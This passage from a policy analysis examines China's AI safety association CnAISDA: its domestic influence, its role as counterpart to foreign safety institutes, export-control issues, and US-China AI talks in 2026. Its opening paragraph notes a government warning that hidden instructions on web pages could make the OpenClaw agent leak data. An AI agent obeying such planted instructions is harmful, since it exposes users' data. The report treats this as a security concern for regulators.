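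China's response to the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026 is one example. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. In mid-March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. About a week later, the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using OpenClaw safely, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing it. Tsinghua and CAICT contributed technical work in their own names. Concordia AI's account of the episode describes no role for CnAISDA, although its eight institutions might have commented jointly on agent safety.

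#### Whether the launch raised the members' standing

Singer and colleagues predicted in 2025 that CnAISDA's real impact would come through its members and experts, who had gained political capital from the launch. WG9 shows that members did gain influence over policy, as predicted, but not that the launch helped them do so.

The leading experts already had high standing. Xi had sent Andrew Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, Zeng Yi sat on a national committee on AI governance, and Xue advised the State Council. A website and an event in Paris probably gave them little additional access to policymakers in Beijing.

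CnAISDA's launch may have helped make existential risk an acceptable subject more than it helped the association's leaders. When the government backs a body that talks openly about this risk, a cautious official can raise it at a meeting without seeming eccentric. Singer and colleagues similarly write that CnAISDA gives legitimacy to its leaders' concerns. This kind of influence leaves few traces, so it can't be confirmed or ruled out from the policy record. But the subject was not taboo before the launch, since the first framework had already discussed loss of control.

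Geopolitechs is more sceptical about the influence of experts in general and finds that much of the academic debate on AI governance seems to have little effect on policy. Singer and colleagues themselves wrote in June 2025 that they did not yet know whether CnAISDA could turn its new standing into policy change at home. They proposed the World AI Conference that July as an early test of how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

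Companies presented safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, but Premier Li Qiang used the conference to support a World AI Cooperation Organization, and AI Frontiers concluded that frontier safety still came second to development and growth. Xi's speech a year later showed more interest in safety from the top leadership, but the association is not known to have influenced it.

### Whether a single institute would have had more influence

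A single institute would have had some advantages over CnAISDA wherever the government put it. Its staff could have drafted proposals full time, its director could have attended meetings between ministries, and it could have presented test results as its own. Its influence would have depended heavily on which ministry ran it.

An institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would have had the most influence on policy. The CAC could have added the institute's tests for cyberattacks or biological risks to its registration procedure, which companies must already follow. But the CAC's usual concerns might have taken over, and the institute might have spent its time checking chatbots for political mistakes.

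Under the NDRC, an institute would have been close to the agency that coordinates AI policy, but it would still have had to persuade the CAC to change the tests. Under the industry ministry, it would have been similar to CAICT, but with a more impressive name.

These agencies also answer to different leaders. Cai Qi oversees the CAC, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang the NDRC, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing the industry ministry. Asia Society thinks Xi has deliberately balanced the portfolios instead of putting AI under one chain of command. An institute under one of these leaders would have had to win over the others, or get Xi to do so.

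Even with formal status, a safety institute seeking access to unreleased models could have expected resistance. The National Data Administration has a mandate and a director, yet its early attempts to take stock of companies' data reportedly met resistance.

CnAISDA's members have ties to several government bodies, but the network design deserves little credit for them. The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT lead a group under the CAC's standards committee, CAICT also works for the industry ministry, and Tsinghua's institute advises the foreign ministry. The members had these ties without CnAISDA, and most would have kept them if China had founded an institute instead. But the CAC might have been less willing to let Zhou chair WG9 if he had left to run an institute for the NDRC.

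A single institute would probably have had more influence than CnAISDA, and much more if it had belonged to the CAC. But it might not have had more influence than the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT have now.

The planned AI legislation could change this. As late as 2025, according to AI Safety in China, the government seemed in no hurry to pass a comprehensive AI law. By March 2026, two leading groups of legal scholars were calling for rules on extreme risks, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University proposed a permanent centre where industry, safety experts and regulators would assess the risks of open-source AI together. More than a year after CnAISDA's launch, they wrote that China lacked adequate mechanisms for this. A law creating such a centre would have to place it either under one ministry or above them all.

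## Serving as China's counterpart abroad

CnAISDA's clearest task is to speak for China to other countries' safety institutes. Xue Lan claimed that role at the Paris launch, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance repeated the claim in July 2026, describing the association as "representing China". No known government document gives CnAISDA this authority, so foreigners have to judge the claim by what the association can do for them.

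Suppose Britain's AISI finds that a new open-weight Chinese model can plan an attack on a power grid. It needs someone in China who will receive the warning and know what to do with it. It also needs someone who can run the same test, so that the two sides agree on the facts before they argue about remedies, and someone who can commit the Chinese government to a response, such as alerting grid operators or asking the developer to delay its next release.

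CnAISDA can put foreigners in touch with the right experts, but it depends on its members to run tests and has no known power to make commitments on the government's behalf.

### Someone to call

Foreign scientists can easily find Chinese colleagues through CnAISDA, because its leading figures were well known abroad before it existed. Those figures have also kept up their contacts abroad. Fu Ying, for example, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

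The association itself keeps in touch mainly through meetings. It held panels at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where Chinese companies' safety commitments also appeared under its name. At the 2026 conference, on 18 July, it organised a closed workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure.

The workshop covered how to assess the risks of frontier models, develop safety standards, and cooperate internationally. In the open discussion, participants talked about whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role AI safety institutions should play. They presumably discussed CnAISDA's own role too, since outsiders have been asking about it from the beginning.

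More than 70 people took part, including members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea belong to the international network of institutes, and the Netherlands is represented through the European Union. CnAISDA can therefore bring together people from the network's countries, although it is unclear from the published account whether any of them worked for a safety institute.

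The only co-host from outside Tsinghua was the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a think tank under China's state publisher for foreign audiences. This choice suggests that one purpose of the workshop was to explain China to foreigners, since an institute that wanted to compare test results might have preferred CAICT or another testing body.

Tsinghua's account reports no agreement or joint project. Closed meetings can still be useful, because a tester who has met a colleague in Shanghai is more likely to write to that person later. But in an emergency, the person who answers has to be on duty, understand a technical report, have a secure way to receive details of an unrepaired flaw, and know which official to tell next. CnAISDA has announced no such emergency contact.

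### Someone able to run a joint test

In a joint test, two teams run the same tasks on the same version of a model under the same conditions, then compare their scores. If the scores differ, the teams look for the cause. One team may have allowed more time or translated the questions badly.

CnAISDA has no testers, so it would have to pass any testing to a member. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be the natural choice, because it already uses Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing program. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has done red-teaming with Singapore. But both can work with foreign partners without the association, and a foreign institute that wanted a test done by a certain date would do better to ask the laboratory directly.

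China is still not one of the ten members of the institutes' network, and it is not known to have taken part in the network's joint tests. Its absence from the tests is less certain, because the network could invite an outside laboratory to a single exercise.

Politics is a better explanation for China's exclusion than CnAISDA's lack of testers. Kenya became a member without having an institute, and China has far more people who can test models than Kenya. Asia Society writes that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. A better-organised Chinese body would have met the same reluctance.

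China may also have reservations about joining a network whose rules others have written, and it is not known to have applied. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May 2026 that China and the United States should exchange methods for evaluating models, but that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone. Cai does not speak for the government. Still, a country that joined the network now would be adopting methods that the other members have been developing since 2024.

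Access to models is another obstacle. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a system's safety properly without access to it. According to Asia Society, people in Washington can easily interpret this as pressure to hand over sensitive American technology.

Testing open-weight models would avoid much of the difficulty, because both sides can already download them. But if they tested only Chinese models, China would be opening its companies to scrutiny and getting nothing in return. It would be fairer to test a Chinese and a Western open-weight model together. The network's first joint test used a model from Meta, so there is a precedent for including a Western one.

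### The blacklisting of the Beijing Academy

In March 2025, about six weeks after the Paris launch, the US government put BAAI on its Entity List. (Donald Trump had taken office in January, though Asia Society attributes the listing to the Biden administration.) Suppliers need a licence to provide a listed organisation with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules, and the government often refuses. The rules also apply when a company in another country passes on American products.

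Under the listing, BAAI's researchers can still attend a workshop with Americans and read their papers, because published research and open-source software mostly fall outside the rules. The rules become an obstacle when cooperation involves unpublished material, such as a simulated company network that testers keep secret so that developers cannot train their models on it.

Whether the other seven members share this trouble depends on how foreigners deal with them. The listing names BAAI, and the others did not become listed by appearing beside it on a website. If CAISI gave an unpublished test to the Shanghai laboratory, BAAI's listing would not matter as long as the laboratory kept the test to itself. (CAISI would still have to check whether other export rules applied.)

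If CAISI gave the same test to CnAISDA for its members to use, it would need either a licence or a reliable way to exclude BAAI, which is a member. CnAISDA could not easily ensure that exclusion, because it has no known staff to hold the material and no known legal identity under which to sign an agreement. The network therefore protects its members only when foreigners approach them individually, and in those cases the association contributes little beyond an introduction.

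Foreign institutes could avoid more cooperation with CnAISDA than the law requires. An institute's lawyer may find it easier to advise against all cooperation than to check who will see each file. This is hard to detect from outside, because institutes do not announce the meetings they decline. The listing has not ended all contact, however. People from the American delegation attended the July 2026 workshop, 16 months after the listing, although Tsinghua's account still named BAAI among the founders.

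CnAISDA could reduce the risk by expelling BAAI, but that would look like letting Washington choose its members. A better solution would be a small secretariat with its own computers and a written rule on what each member receives. Foreign institutes could then deal with the association without dealing with BAAI.

If Beijing had made BAAI its standalone national safety institute, Washington's blacklisting of BAAI would have covered China's whole counterpart. With a network, foreigners who cannot share a test with BAAI can still turn to Shanghai or Tsinghua. Washington might have hesitated to blacklist an official counterpart, but it would be unwise to design an institution on that assumption.

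### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments can discuss AI without their safety institutes. AI Safety in China reported that China and Britain began a formal AI dialogue in 2025. China and the United States held theirs in Geneva in May 2024, before CnAISDA existed. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, and White House and State Department officials led for the United States.

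Asia Society thinks the Geneva talks were short-lived mainly because generalists ran them, without institutions that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. Later that year, though, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to June 2026. It required a commitment from the presidents but no testing of models.

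When Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume talks. China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue between governments but gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

Experts close to CnAISDA made suggestions for the talks. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua security centre that later co-hosted the July workshop, proposed technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, shared terms for describing risks, exercises simulating incidents, and a way to communicate during real ones. She argued that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. She speaks for the Tsinghua centre in the published summary of her proposals, which does not mention CnAISDA.

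#### Who leads for China

Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the dialogue for China and Bessent leads it for the United States. The two set it up within the existing talks on trade and the economy, according to China's commerce ministry (2026) in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*. They held a first session during the round of 20 to 23 September, and agreed to meet again by the end of November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel after the summit in Washington that followed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

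He Lifeng can commit the government in ways no professor can. He sits on the Politburo and oversees finance as well as trade talks with the United States. Asia Society says his network still has influence inside the NDRC, the planning agency to which CnAISDA reportedly belongs. This gives the association a possible route to the talks, though there is no evidence that anyone has used it.

Even He does not control every agency whose help an agreement would need. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) falls under Cai Qi, and the military and the Ministry of State Security each report to the top leadership through their own channels. If the United States warned China about a dangerous model, He could promise an answer, but the CAC might have to restrict the service and the Ministry of State Security might have to look for attackers.

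*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, describes the questions left for the November AI dialogue between China and the United States. The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would also have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

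CnAISDA's members could help with most of this. The Shanghai laboratory has already drawn up thresholds for unacceptable risk, and officials from two members help lead TC260's working group on AI safety. But the negotiators could just as well ask the laboratory, CAICT or TC260 directly.

#### The meeting due by November

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would move forward in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet around an Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the first publicly described agenda item that clearly required people who test models.

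It is unclear whether the session took place. On 19 November Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue. Five days later, a photo caption beside Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. An editor may have reused an old caption, or the officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen or in the last days of the month.

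Other disputes could easily have hindered the dialogue because it is part of the trade talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains on the relationship after the summit.

CnAISDA has no known part in the dialogue. The commerce ministry did not mention it when announcing the arrangements in September, but that is weak evidence by itself, since the ministry named no technical body from either country and advisers often attend such talks without being named. Whether the association helps staff the incident channel would be a better test of its standing. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel.

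CnAISDA would be a poor choice to run that channel. A serious warning might contain details of a flaw that criminals could use the same day, and eight institutions with different superiors are too many to keep it secret. CNCERT already handles urgent technical warnings. CnAISDA's experts could be more useful afterwards, when the two sides try to work out why a model behaved as it did.

### An agency on one side and a network on the other

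Asia Society argues that it could be hard to name technical counterparts for the dialogue because CAISI and CnAISDA are organized differently. CAISI is an agency with its own testers, whom an American negotiator can bring along. A Chinese negotiator working through CnAISDA would first have to decide which members to bring. Repeated meetings would require the same people each time, with permission to share results and some assurance that officials at home would listen to them. Asia Society therefore thinks the dialogue may lead China to concentrate testing in a few members with more power, and it would welcome that.

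The argument is plausible because fear of exclusion from the international network reportedly helped create CnAISDA. A dialogue led by a vice premier would put much more pressure on the bureaucracy than that fear did.

The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT would be the obvious members to empower because they have the best-documented tests and their officials already work together in TC260. BAAI would be an awkward choice because it has been blacklisted, as Asia Society says. Tsinghua has the best foreign contacts but has published less about its tests, so it might become less central to the association. The ministries could also revive their old rivalry over who should own a safety institute, since this time the winner would get real work and access to the Americans.

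China could avoid all this by sending different experts for different subjects. The Shanghai laboratory might discuss loss of control at one meeting, and CNCERT might discuss cyberattacks at the next. This would suit a dialogue that meets every few months, but it would work badly for joint tests, where the same team has to use consistent methods in every round.

The American side has also become harder to deal with since Asia Society published its argument in June. By November, CAISI had a new name, only an acting head and an informal line to the White House. Chinese officials may see little reason to reorganise their testers to match an agency whose position keeps changing.

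By November, China had given no public sign that it had chosen a smaller group. In June, Asia Society wrote that it would watch for Zeng Yi in the Chinese delegation as an indication of Beijing's approach. The delegation's member list would be good evidence in general. If the same two or three testing institutions appeared at several sessions, consolidation would have begun even without an announcement.

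### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main international vehicle for AI safety governance. Premier Li Qiang had supported the idea that July, and Xi promoted it at a summit that autumn, although AI Safety in China still found the details sparse. The organisation was founded in July 2026 and is based in Shanghai, where CnAISDA held its workshop the same month.

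The workshop shows that CnAISDA had not disappeared, but a closed evening for 70 people is compatible with a minor role, so it does not refute the prediction about China's *main* vehicle. The attention of China's leaders is better evidence, and it favours the new organisation, which Xi and Li have both promoted in person. Neither is known to have promoted CnAISDA publicly. TC260's latest safety framework also recommends the new organisation as a platform for international cooperation.

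The prediction is less convincing if it means that the new organisation will take over CnAISDA's work. An organisation for governments can negotiate principles, arrange training for poorer countries and give China a leading place in a forum it helped to design. But a safety institute in London or Singapore that wants to know how the Shanghai laboratory scored a model needs to talk to the testers, and going through diplomats would slow this down. CnAISDA describes its purpose in this narrower way, as a platform for dialogue with AI safety research institutions around the world.

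CnAISDA could also work with the new organisation, whose staff will need technical advice if they want to say anything definite about frontier models. CnAISDA's members could supply it. That would give the association a more official audience, but mostly among governments that had joined a Chinese-led body. It would not bring CnAISDA closer to the ten members of the institutes' network unless they also joined the new organisation.

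CnAISDA would lose its remaining role abroad if the new organisation set up its own technical office and the foreign institutes began to call that office instead. Even a small office, with a director and a few permanent testers, would have more in-house capacity than CnAISDA is known to have.
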